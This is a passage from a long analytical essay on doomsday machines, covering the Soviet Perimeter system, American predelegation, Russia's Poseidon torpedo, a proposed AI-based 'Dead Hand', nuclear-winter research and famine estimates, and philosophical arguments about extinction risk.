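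Hoffman admitted that he had no proof of why the Soviets kept the system secret, but he suspected that they felt insecure and feared the Americans would target it if they learned of it. Thompson also thought that publicity would have made it easier to trick or disable, and added that the Soviets were so secretive that they did not tell their own arms negotiators. These are better reasons for hiding how a system works than for hiding that it exists.

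Thompson also thought that Perimeter "was built to deter the Soviet Union", by giving its leaders a reason not to fire on a false warning. Without it, a leader whose radars reported an attack had perhaps ten minutes to launch or lose the chance. Perimeter let him switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow without him if the attack was real and nothing would happen if it wasn't.

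Perimeter might make a leader less willing to launch on an uncertain warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values being able to retaliate against a real attack at 100 and avoiding a war started by mistake at 1,000. If waiting means losing the ability to retaliate, he should launch when he is more than about 91 per cent sure that the attack is real (1,000 divided by 1,100). If Perimeter would preserve four-fifths of that ability, waiting puts only 20 at risk, and he should launch only when he is more than 98 per cent sure. This effect doesn't depend on frightening anyone, so keeping the system secret doesn't weaken it.

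The explanation plausibly describes what Perimeter could do, but there is less evidence that this was its purpose. Thompson's Wired article supports the explanation by quoting Yarynich as saying that the system removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and the military. But Korobushin, in the interview where he described the Dead Hand, said that the main Soviet objective had been a command system that could launch as soon as sensors detected an American attack. Soviet missiles could be ready in 60 seconds, and an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, firing on warning remained the main option in Soviet doctrine. Perimeter gave leaders an alternative, but no public document shows whether any of them would have used it.

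Thompson thought Perimeter had made the world safer on balance, while Hoffman and Yarynich thought keeping it secret was a dangerous mistake. Both judgments can be right. The system may have made a hasty Soviet launch less likely, but an American planner who didn't know about it could still have believed that a strike on Moscow would prevent retaliation.

### The American arrangements

The United States faced the same problem and solved it mainly by giving more people the authority to fire. On 19 January 1961, the day before the presidential inauguration, General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, showed John F. Kennedy a book of instructions on the "existing advance authorizations for the use of atomic weapons". They were meant to ensure that the country could not be caught by surprise. Burr (2020) notes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the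 Cold War* that these predelegation arrangements remained highly secret for many years.

Blair wrote that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation under conditions much like those that would trigger the Soviet system, notably a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He wrote that versions of this authority existed from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed that it was still in effect in 1993. He called it the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry".

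The United States had some of the same equipment. For much of the Cold War it kept a command post in the air around the clock, so that an officer could still order retaliation after an attack had destroyed Washington. From the 1960s until 1991 it also had emergency communications rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would have broadcast launch orders in flight. American missile crews would still have had to receive the order and turn their keys, whereas the signal from the Soviet rockets could launch missiles without any action by the crews. Korobushin said that the Soviets had developed a "similar but better" system in 1977, after the Americans began putting command centres in aircraft.

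Predelegation left the decision to people who could look at the evidence and think, but it gave more people that authority, in peacetime as well as in a crisis. A commander might lose contact with Washington for some ordinary reason. Perimeter kept the authority at the top until the leaders released it, then passed it to a few junior officers with very little information. According to the Sovietologist blog, the loosely controlled American weapons of the 1950s and 1960s had been far more dangerous than Perimeter.

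Washington let Moscow know about the airborne command post because it was meant to deter, but hid the advance authorizations, so the Soviets were not alone in keeping retaliation arrangements secret. American deterrence still rests on a guarantee that the forces "can strike under any circumstances", in the words of the Institute for Security and Technology's May 2026 primer, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

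### Poseidon

Poseidon is the weapon people now most often compare to Szilard's. It is a Russian torpedo about 20 metres long, with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo dates from the 1950s, when Soviet planners considered it as an alternative to missiles for delivering heavy warheads.

The public first learned of the modern version in November 2015, when Russian state television showed a page of a military briefing, supposedly by accident. The page described a weapon that would damage an enemy's coastal economy and leave wide areas too radioactive to use for a long time. President Putin announced it in March 2018, along with other new weapons, as an answer to American missile defences. McNamara had warned Kosygin in 1967 that missile defences would provoke this kind of reaction.

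Russian claims for Poseidon describe vast destruction along coasts, but not worldwide. *Под шум боя* (Горбунов 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, presents the weapon as guaranteed to destroy large targets on an enemy's coast. The military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told the newspaper that a retaliatory strike would destroy everything along any opponent's shore and raise a tsunami. *«Όπλο της Αποκάλυψης»* (Fourlis 2026) reports that some Western analysts go further, claiming that a single Poseidon could cause a gigantic radioactive tsunami and make whole coastal zones and large cities uninhabitable for decades.

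Noviny.sk's *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (2026), however, reports that Western analysts think Russia is probably exaggerating what the weapon can do. Early reports, for example, put the warhead at 100 megatons, twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. In 2018 the Russian news agency TASS quoted a defence industry source who put the maximum at 2 megatons, far less than the largest Castle test of 1954. Both figures served someone's interests, and neither has been independently measured.

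Russia tested the Poseidon torpedo on 28 October 2025, and Putin announced the next day that it had run on its own reactor after leaving a submarine. Days later, a shipyard in Severodvinsk launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry it. The *Khabarovsk* began sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). It should carry up to six Poseidons. Russian experts quoted in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), think that the navy may receive the submarine in the next year or two and that the first torpedoes will go on patrol before 2030. They also expect Russia to build more submarines like it, because it would need at least one at sea at all times.

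Poseidon is therefore not yet in regular service, and it would not be a doomsday machine if it were. Nobody in the Russian government has claimed that it would kill everyone, or even everyone in the country it hit. It is meant to damage one enemy's coast, and six of them would leave most of a large country beyond their reach. It also has to travel to its target, whereas the bomb on Teller's blackboard could have been detonated in the backyard. Even a 100-megaton warhead would have a hundredth of the power Teller wanted for Sundial.

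People would also have to decide to launch it. At its reported top speed of 60 to 70 knots, a Poseidon would need well over a day to cross 5,000 kilometres of ocean, so it makes more sense for retaliation than for a surprise attack. Boltenkov said that it could also wait at sea and set off when it received a signal. Like Perimeter, a waiting torpedo could outlast the leaders who had sent it, but someone would still have to send the signal.

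Poseidon adds little to the threat Russia could already make. Russian missiles can destroy coastal cities in half an hour, and American defences could not stop a large attack. If an enemy doubts that Russian leaders would order such an attack, a slower way to carry it out gives that enemy no reason to change its mind. The torpedo is mainly a hedge against missile defences one day becoming very good.

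### The Dead Hand since the Cold War

Russian officials now admit that Perimeter exists, though they say little about how it works. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that it was on duty and could pass launch orders to missiles that other signals could not reach. This fits Podvig's view that Perimeter is a means of communication. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said that the system was functioning and that Russia had improved it. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* notes that it isn't clear what he meant by "functioning" or "improved".

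Russia had reason to keep such a system. After the Soviet collapse, several early-warning radars stood outside Russian territory and most of the warning satellites were near the end of their lives, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. A country that cannot rely on its early warning has more need of a way to retaliate after an attack lands. Russia later spent heavily to modernize its warning and command systems. In November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command "no matter how modern and advanced" it might be, The Moscow Times (2020) reported.

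In the best-known recent reference to the system, on 31 July 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev threatened President Trump during an online quarrel by reminding him how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions". Medvedev was using the system in public, as Belyakov had wanted forty years earlier, but he did not explain what it would do. There was no sign that Russia had switched anything on, and the episode looks like the many Russian statements that Perkovich judged to be reminders, not serious threats.

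In an August 2019 article in War on the Rocks, the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own Dead Hand, based on artificial intelligence. They argued that faster and stealthier Russian missiles were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. Their system would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made in advance.

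The proposal went further than Perimeter, which waits for explosions and so can act slowly. A system meant to make up for lost minutes would have to act on warnings, which would expose it to false alarms like those of 1960 to 1995. It would also need to learn to recognise a nuclear attack from simulations, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Critics immediately raised the risk of false alarms. A month later Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre and was one of the technology's keenest advocates, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use it.

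The problem that Lowther and McGiffin described is real, but forces that can survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, also give a president time. The United States has used automation to gather and pass on warnings since the 1950s. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from *The New Fire*, compares the Dead Hand with SAGE, a computer network that combined radar reports of possible Soviet air attacks. SAGE informed decision-makers but could not launch a retaliatory strike.

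In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would maintain human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them, and the US Congress wrote a similar principle into that year's defence act. Russia was not a party to the 2022 declaration or the Biden-Xi agreement.

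These political promises come with no means of checking them. An inspector could count missiles but could hardly tell from outside whether software or an officer sends the final signal. The promises also don't specify which human must have control. They would rule out the machine that Belyakov asked for in 1985 but allow Perimeter as Yarynich described it, with three or four officers in a bunker making the decision after the government has been destroyed.

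## Do ordinary nuclear arsenals already amount to one?

Poseidon could not destroy the world, but a war fought with thousands of ordinary warheads might come much closer. Ellsberg went further in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), writing that "the United States and Russia each have an actual Doomsday Machine".

Ellsberg uses "doomsday machine" to mean a whole system of people, weapons, electronics, plans, training and doctrine, rather than a buried bomb wired to a computer. He thinks this system might well destroy civilization around the world if its operators received a false warning or expected an attack during a crisis, and that nobody can know the probability, though it may be high. He saw part of the system from the inside in the early 1960s, when he was a consultant to the Pentagon and the White House and helped draft McNamara's plans for nuclear war.

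### From 600 million deaths to nearly everyone

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that carrying out the country's war plans would kill about 600 million people, a fifth of the three billion then alive. Ellsberg thinks a third to a half of the world's population would have been a better estimate.

Teller had once listed on his blackboard a bomb that would kill everyone on Earth, but he later denied that existing weapons could do this. When Ellsberg asked him in 1982, he said emphatically that hydrogen bombs could not kill "more than a quarter of the earth's population". Ellsberg regarded this as an optimistic way of presenting the figure.

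Neither estimate allowed for what smoke might do to the climate, though at least one official had worried about such effects. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, Physics Today, 2026) quotes a 1958 memo to President Eisenhower from Robert Cutler, his national security assistant. Describing a war exercise, Cutler noted that nobody knew what such a war would do to the weather or to crops, and added, "It is possible that life on the planet might be extinguished."

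Ellsberg's case depends on nuclear winter, which scientists first described a year after his exchange with Teller. He argues that smoke from burning cities would have starved nearly all of the world's three billion people, making the American plans alone about five times as deadly as the Joint Chiefs believed. He also thinks a fraction of today's smaller arsenals could cause a nuclear winter.

### The chain from fire to famine

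Nuclear winter would happen in steps, and each depends on the one before:

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities and industrial areas.
2. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly.
3. The smoke rises into the stratosphere, above the clouds and rain that would otherwise wash it out.
4. The soot spreads around the world, blocks sunlight for years and cools the surface.
5. Harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.
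6. People starve.

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a paper on the atmosphere after a nuclear war, subtitled "Twilight at Noon". The next year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the calculations that gave nuclear winter its name, and Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov modelled the effect in Moscow. The early models predicted freezing temperatures in summer. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a history of the dispute, Ross (2025) writes that larger studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but still found that a major war between the superpowers would be catastrophic for the whole planet.

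*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is the most thorough recent review, in which a committee of the US National Academies reassessed the evidence at Congress's request. The committee concluded that uncertainty grows with each step in the causal chain, and that the largest gaps in knowledge concern the fires and their emissions at the start and the behaviour of people and economies at the end.

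Some of its findings make the older predictions look too high. Many earlier studies assumed the two sides would explode tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than anyone now has. Some assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed that researchers model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, summed up the committee's advice in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* as paying less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

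The committee did no modelling of its own, did not estimate the effects of any particular war, and left out radioactive fallout because Congress had not asked for it. Its report therefore does not confirm or refute Ellsberg's claim, but it does show that the claim is weakest at the start of its causal chain.

### Does the smoke rise high enough?

A bombed city can burn in a firestorm, in which many fires merge and a column of hot air carries the smoke upward, as happened in Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima. Researchers on both sides mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about how much soot modern cities would produce and how much of it would reach the stratosphere.

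*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a Los Alamos study, modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, from the fireballs through the fires to the effects on the world's climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The effects on global temperature were much smaller than others had found and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

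The same team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere from the start, as earlier researchers had done, and got roughly the same effects. So the two groups largely agree on how the climate would respond to that much soot. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traced their opposite conclusions to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

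Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation, set in part of Atlanta around a country club, had too little fuel and too much wind. They also said the simulation was too short and left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in the smoke cloud. That heat would lift the smoke further, though rain from the cloud might also remove some of it.

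In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists reported new simulations with a range of fuel loads and defended their choice of wind speed and run length. They accepted that the heat in the cloud needed more research and that their fire had not become a firestorm. But they argued that firestorms were unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where most buildings are concrete.

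A third group got results in between. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, combined a detailed model of individual fires with a global climate model. In their simulations, the soot affected the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work, and the size of the effect varied greatly with the fuel and the composition of the smoke.

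Real fires give mixed evidence. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan predicted something like a local nuclear winter that might disrupt the Asian monsoon, but it didn't happen. According to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), the smoke blocked 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight in the region but rose no higher than about 6,100 metres and soon washed out. Burning oil wells in a desert differ from a burning city, but the episode embarrassed those who had expected smoke to rise by itself.

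Wildfires have since shown that sunlight can lift smoke high into the atmosphere. *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) describes a cloud of smoke that satellites tracked to an altitude of 35 kilometres. Sunlight heated the soot, which warmed the surrounding air and made it rise. This is strong evidence that smoke which gets high enough will climb further, but much weaker evidence about how much smoke a war would put there, because the soot from these fires came to no more than about 20,000 tonnes, 1/250 of the 5 million tonnes used in studies of a small nuclear war.

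Scientists have used a log entry from the Hiroshima bombing to calculate how high the smoke rose, RIA Novosti reported in November 2026. The navigator of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb, wrote in his log at 10:52 that the cloud had gone, 97 minutes after the explosion. Better knowledge of Hiroshima would help to test models of firestorms, but it would not show how a modern city of concrete and plastic burns.

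Ross thinks institutional interest explains much of the dispute. University scientists and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects. The laboratories that design American weapons have questioned those findings, and they benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. He grants that neither side has been politically neutral and that not all criticism of the university scientists is dubious. The pattern is a good reason to want a test by people outside both camps. But it doesn't show whether a concrete city would burn in a firestorm, and on that question the Los Alamos scientists have a serious argument.

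Their study also covers only a regional war, while Ellsberg's claim is about the American and Russian arsenals. A war between the United States and Russia would start far more fires, many of them in cities quite unlike those of South Asia. Ellsberg's claim fails if smoke from burning cities generally stays low, but the larger war could still be disastrous if some of the smoke rises higher.

### How many people would starve?

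The best-known estimate of famine comes from a 2022 study in Nature Food by Lili Xia, Robock and others, which combined models of the climate, crops, fisheries and livestock. The researchers took six amounts of soot from earlier work and estimated how much food each country could produce. They assumed the soot was in the stratosphere and did not calculate how high the smoke would rise. The table gives three of the six cases.

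| Soot in the stratosphere | War assumed | Fall in calories from crops | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 7 per cent | 255 million (4 per cent) |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, with larger arsenals | Up to 50 per cent | 2.5 billion (37 per cent) |
| 150 million tonnes | The United States and its allies against Russia | About 90 per cent | 5.3 billion (80 per cent) |

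The percentages in the last column are shares of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied. The explosions would directly kill far fewer people, about 360 million in the largest war.

These figures depend heavily on what people do. The researchers assumed that all international trade in food would stop and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals. If countries instead shared food equally, gave all the animal feed to people and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, though not in the largest case. So most of the deaths in the smaller wars would come from a failure to share food, which is quite likely because governments often ban exports when harvests are poor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and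 cause water and power systems to fail far from the war.

The study leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would make matters worse, and greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, which might help. It also uses the same underlying climate data as many other food studies, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, which calls for other groups to reproduce the results with other models. One such attempt, published in 2026 and described by the University of Exeter in *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, used a British climate model and found that even a small nuclear conflict could disrupt the climate severely for years. This supports the step from soot to cooling, which was already the least disputed.

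Damage to the ozone layer would add to the harm without changing its scale. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over the next century. A war between the United States and Russia would cause slightly fewer skin cancer deaths than no war at all, because the soot would at first block ultraviolet light. They did not estimate how the extra radiation would affect crops after a smaller war.

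### Famine is not extinction

Even in the famine study's worst case, more than a billion people would still have food. Australia would still grow enough wheat to feed its population, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both would probably receive large numbers of refugees. Ellsberg says that the machine he describes was not likely "to kill every last human". Elsewhere in the same extract he calls the arsenals an existential danger to the species and writes of near-term extinction, but his evidence does not support these stronger claims.

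Others blur the same distinction. In a summary of Stanford's *Drell Lecture 2026*, Toon, one of the 1983 team, notes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the whole population of the Earth. He thinks that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people and that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". He also points to the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75 per cent of known species, a catastrophe that was physically similar but, as he says, more extreme.

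A new UN panel may narrow the range of estimates. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create it, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The independent panel will study the effects of a nuclear war from the first days to decades later, including fallout and changes to climate, health and farming. The Secretary-General appointed 21 members, and their report is due in 2027. The last comparable UN study dates from 1988, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

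Masao Tomonaga, the panel's co-deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at its first meeting in September 2025 that he hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race" (Nation Thailand, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*). No published famine estimate goes that far, and it's awkward for a member of a scientific panel to state the conclusion he hopes for before the work has begun.

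### A punishment that needs no retaliation

Carl Sagan argued in Foreign Affairs in the winter of 1983–84 that if a large first strike burned enough of the enemy's cities, the smoke would cause a nuclear winter that would ruin the attacker's own country, even if the victim never fired back. Robock and Toon later called this "self-assured destruction".

Nuclear winter adds a term to the simple model of deterrence, the loss *S* that the attacker expects its own strike to bring on itself through the climate. The attacker holds back when

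*S* + (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*.

If *S* is larger than *G*, the attack is a mistake even when *p* is zero. With the earlier numbers, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the attacker should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the scientists are right. The attacker does not have to guess whether a president would retaliate, whether any missiles would survive, or whether officers would obey. In theory, this solves the credibility problem that made so many other threats ineffective.

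Nuclear winter solves the credibility problem only for large attacks on cities. It also weakens American threats made on behalf of allies, because the smoke would harm the United States if it carried them out. Dulles's critics had accepted that massive retaliation could work for a country with an atomic monopoly. If Sagan was right, even a monopoly would not make a threat to burn an enemy's cities believable, since the country that did it would starve. Robock and colleagues report that some strategists dislike talk of the humanitarian effects because they fear enemies will conclude that concern for the climate would stop the United States from using its weapons.

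The effect on retaliation is less obvious because it depends on the size of the first strike. After a very large one, smoke would already darken the sky, and the National Academies committee noted that once smoke reaches a certain thickness, adding more may make little difference. The victim would then have less climatic reason to hold back. After a small first strike, the victim's own retaliation might cause the famine. An attacker could exploit this by hitting military bases far from cities, which would force the victim to choose between accepting the attack and starving its own survivors. Schelling's child uses the same tactic on a much smaller scale by wading into the water a little at a time.

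### Why leaders might not be deterred

Self-deterrence works only on leaders who believe in it, and there is little sign that many do. A 2024 National Academies report found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war covered only immediate military effects, mainly blast and some fallout. A president who asked the Pentagon today how many people a war would kill might get an estimate that omits the effects of smoke, much as the Joint Chiefs' estimate did in 1961. Robock and colleagues want Congress to require that the models and planning include the missing effects. They add that the main federal agencies do not fund research on the subject.

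In 2023 Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, raised a different worry with the National Academies committee. He said the United States was "science-driven" but "other nations aren't". If only one side believes in nuclear winter, only that side is deterred by it, and the other gains an advantage in any crisis. Ross replies that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did, and that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the UN study, while the United States abstained. These examples answer Dubey's claim about who listens to scientists, but they are much weaker evidence of what any government would do in a war, when it might doubt the science because it wanted to.

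Gorbachev and Reagan declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Robock and colleagues think research on nuclear winter helped lead to that declaration and to the deep cuts in nuclear arsenals that followed. It may have, but both men had many other reasons for wanting to end the arms race, and neither had been planning a first strike that the prospect of nuclear winter could have deterred.

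Self-deterrence would also be weakest when it mattered most. Leaders convinced that the enemy is about to launch a huge attack will expect the smoke whatever they do, so their own strike will seem to do little extra harm. Striking first could not save their people from the famine unless it destroyed enough enemy missiles to prevent most of the fires, but leaders with ten minutes to decide would be very unlikely to work this out.

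A doomsday machine deters nobody who hasn't heard of it, which is the problem in *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviets in the film at least knew what they had built. If Ellsberg is right, both superpowers had such a machine by the early 1960s and neither government knew until 1983, so for about twenty years the world ran the full risk of a doomsday machine without any of the extra deterrence.

### How far the comparison holds

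Ordinary nuclear arsenals come closer to a doomsday machine in destructiveness than Kahn expected, but they do not fully match one. The worst published estimates would put a war between the United States and Russia near the bottom row of the earlier table, where nearly everyone dies. Those estimates depend on nobody sharing food and on 150 million tonnes of soot reaching the stratosphere, which is the least certain step. With much less soot, the result would be a terrible war and a global food crisis. Ellsberg has shown that a doomsday on this scale is possible and that governments have not taken the possibility seriously, but he states as fact that it would happen, which the evidence since 2018 does not support.

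The comparison is weak on automation because people still have to decide whether to launch, and in every false alarm described earlier someone's judgment stopped the process. Ellsberg can fairly reply that they would decide poorly, within minutes and following plans that others wrote long before. The system he describes is dangerous because it narrows human choice, but Kahn's machine removed that choice.

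Nuclear arsenals resemble the version of the doomsday machine that Kahn thought nobody would pay for, a world-destroying device controlled by a few leaders. They lack the theoretical appeal of his automatic machine, because an enemy can still doubt that those leaders would use them. Kahn was confident that the United States and NATO would not buy a system that put one or two billion people at risk. If estimates of famine after a nuclear war are even roughly right, they had already bought such a system, and they have kept it for more than forty years since scientists first warned of the danger.

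Kahn also predicted that bystanders would object to a weapon that endangered them over someone else's quarrel, and they have objected to nuclear weapons. A hundred countries have now joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, though no nuclear-armed state has. Ross writes that the danger of severe climatic disruption was an important part of the case for the treaty.

Nobody set out to turn nuclear arsenals into a doomsday machine, and Ellsberg finds some hope in that. Making Kahn's device less destructive would have defeated its purpose, but a government could cut its arsenal, or stop aiming at cities, and still have a deterrent. Ellsberg argues that if both countries removed their arsenals' power to end civilization, neither would have a strategic reason to rebuild it.

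Ellsberg's first step would be to dismantle the American Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps ready to launch within minutes because Russia could attack their silos. That would remove much of the pressure to act on a false alarm and so make the system less automatic. Ellsberg claims that it would also abolish the threat of nuclear winter, but that is doubtful, since submarines would still carry enough warheads to burn a great many cities. New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

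## What have students of catastrophic risk drawn from this history?

Ellsberg conceded that the doomsday machine he described would probably leave some people alive. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about how much it matters that some would survive. They first discussed the question as "nuclear ethics", according to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and the conversation faded after the Cold War. It revived under the name "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

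### Everyone, or nearly everyone

The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, asked readers to imagine that something had left everyone sterile but otherwise unharmed. Nobody would die early, but humanity would end when the last person died. Schell thought a nuclear war that killed everyone would cause both billions of deaths and the loss of all future generations, and that the horror of the first could hide the second.

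In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to say the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, so nearly all of human history might still lie ahead of them.

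Parfit seems to have been right about most people. The British Psychological Society reports that the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues put versions of the comparison to 1,251 members of the British public, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but they did not think the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying. More participants thought so when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, which fits Schell's suspicion that the deaths hide what else is lost in extinction.

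On Parfit's view, a doomsday machine is a much worse choice. In the earlier comparison, with its invented numbers, the machine cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but a disaster would kill everyone instead of a quarter of humanity. Suppose that extinction is a thousand times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents every later life, and that humanity would recover from an ordinary war. The machine then reduces expected harm only if its chance of going off, for any reason, is below 1 in 400,000 a year. Eliminating accidents would not be enough, because the machine still left a 1 in 500 chance of war each year, which is 800 times too high.

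Schell went further and called the stake infinite, "humanly speaking". Since "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", he argued, people who know that nuclear war might cause extinction have no right to gamble on it. His argument rules out a doomsday machine, but it equally rules out every arsenal that carries any risk of extinction. Someone who accepted it would have no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to an even chance.

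Bostrom avoids this problem. He notes that some risk of extinction remains whatever people do, so anyone who judged each choice by its worst outcome would have to act as if extinction were coming and simply enjoy the present. He suggests maximizing the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any that avoids existential disaster. By that rule, a doomsday machine is worth having only if it makes extinction less likely overall. With the same invented numbers, the machine's risk of 0.3 per cent a year would be the smaller danger only if an ordinary nuclear war had more than a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone.

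The evidence does not support such a high figure. Schell relied on damage to the ozone layer, according to The New York Review of Books, but recent estimates of that damage are far below what would cause extinction. Brian Martin concluded in *The fate of extinction arguments* that Schell's case for a significant chance of extinction did not hold up under examination. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord guessed that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he said this was not clear.

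### Counting only the living

Some philosophers deny that people who will never exist can lose anything. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a third child she could have had but didn't. It is hard to name anyone who is worse off because that child was never born. If the same is true of all the generations that extinction would prevent, then the badness of extinction lies in the deaths it causes. On this view, a war that killed everyone in 1960 would have been worse than Parfit's 99 per cent war by 30 million deaths, about 1 per cent of the total.

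The earlier comparison counted only the living, and the machine came out ahead once the risk of an accident fell below 1 in 2,000 a year. Someone who counts this way could therefore accept a sufficiently reliable doomsday machine, while someone who shares Parfit's view would reject it at almost any level of reliability engineers could hope to demonstrate.

In a later paper, Parfit argued against the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a nuclear policy poisons land and shortens lives there two centuries later, the people affected would never have existed under a different policy. The policy has not made any of them worse off, yet it still seems worse than the alternative. This is a strong objection to counting only harms to particular people, but it doesn't show that a world with more people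 is better, as Parfit's weighting of extinction requires.

Even the narrower view, which counts only people already alive, does not justify a government in considering only its own citizens. During the Cold War, people arguing about deterrence often asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under communism or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that the question left out people in other countries and future generations. Kahn's bystanders, who did not feel that the quarrel was theirs, were alive in 1960, so they matter on either view.

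### Who would want such a threat?

Kahn expected contented powers to reject the doomsday machine but worried about desperate or ambitious ones. Émile P. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, finds that very few people would want to end humanity. Most terrorists have political goals that require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. The exceptions include fanatics who believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, people who would end humanity to protect the rest of nature, and people who want to kill as many others as they can before they die.

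*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. It lists extortion among the motives for mass destruction, alongside hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity, but only the extortionist wants something that the rest of the world could give him. Someone who wants everyone dead would make a poor blackmailer, because he has nothing to ask for and no reason to spare those who give in.

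An automatic doomsday machine would be useful to fanatics who did not own it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts people who might try to destroy humanity by their aims, one of which is to start an apocalyptic war. Kahn's machine would respond to a handful of nuclear explosions, whoever had caused them, so a government that installed it to deter a rational enemy would also give people who cannot be deterred a way to kill everyone.

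Governments that are losing a war are the most likely to make the threat seriously, as Szilard supposed in 1950, and their threats are also easier to believe. The threat in the two-move game failed because conceding was less bad for the threatener than carrying it out, but a leader who expects to be executed after a defeat may see little difference between the two.

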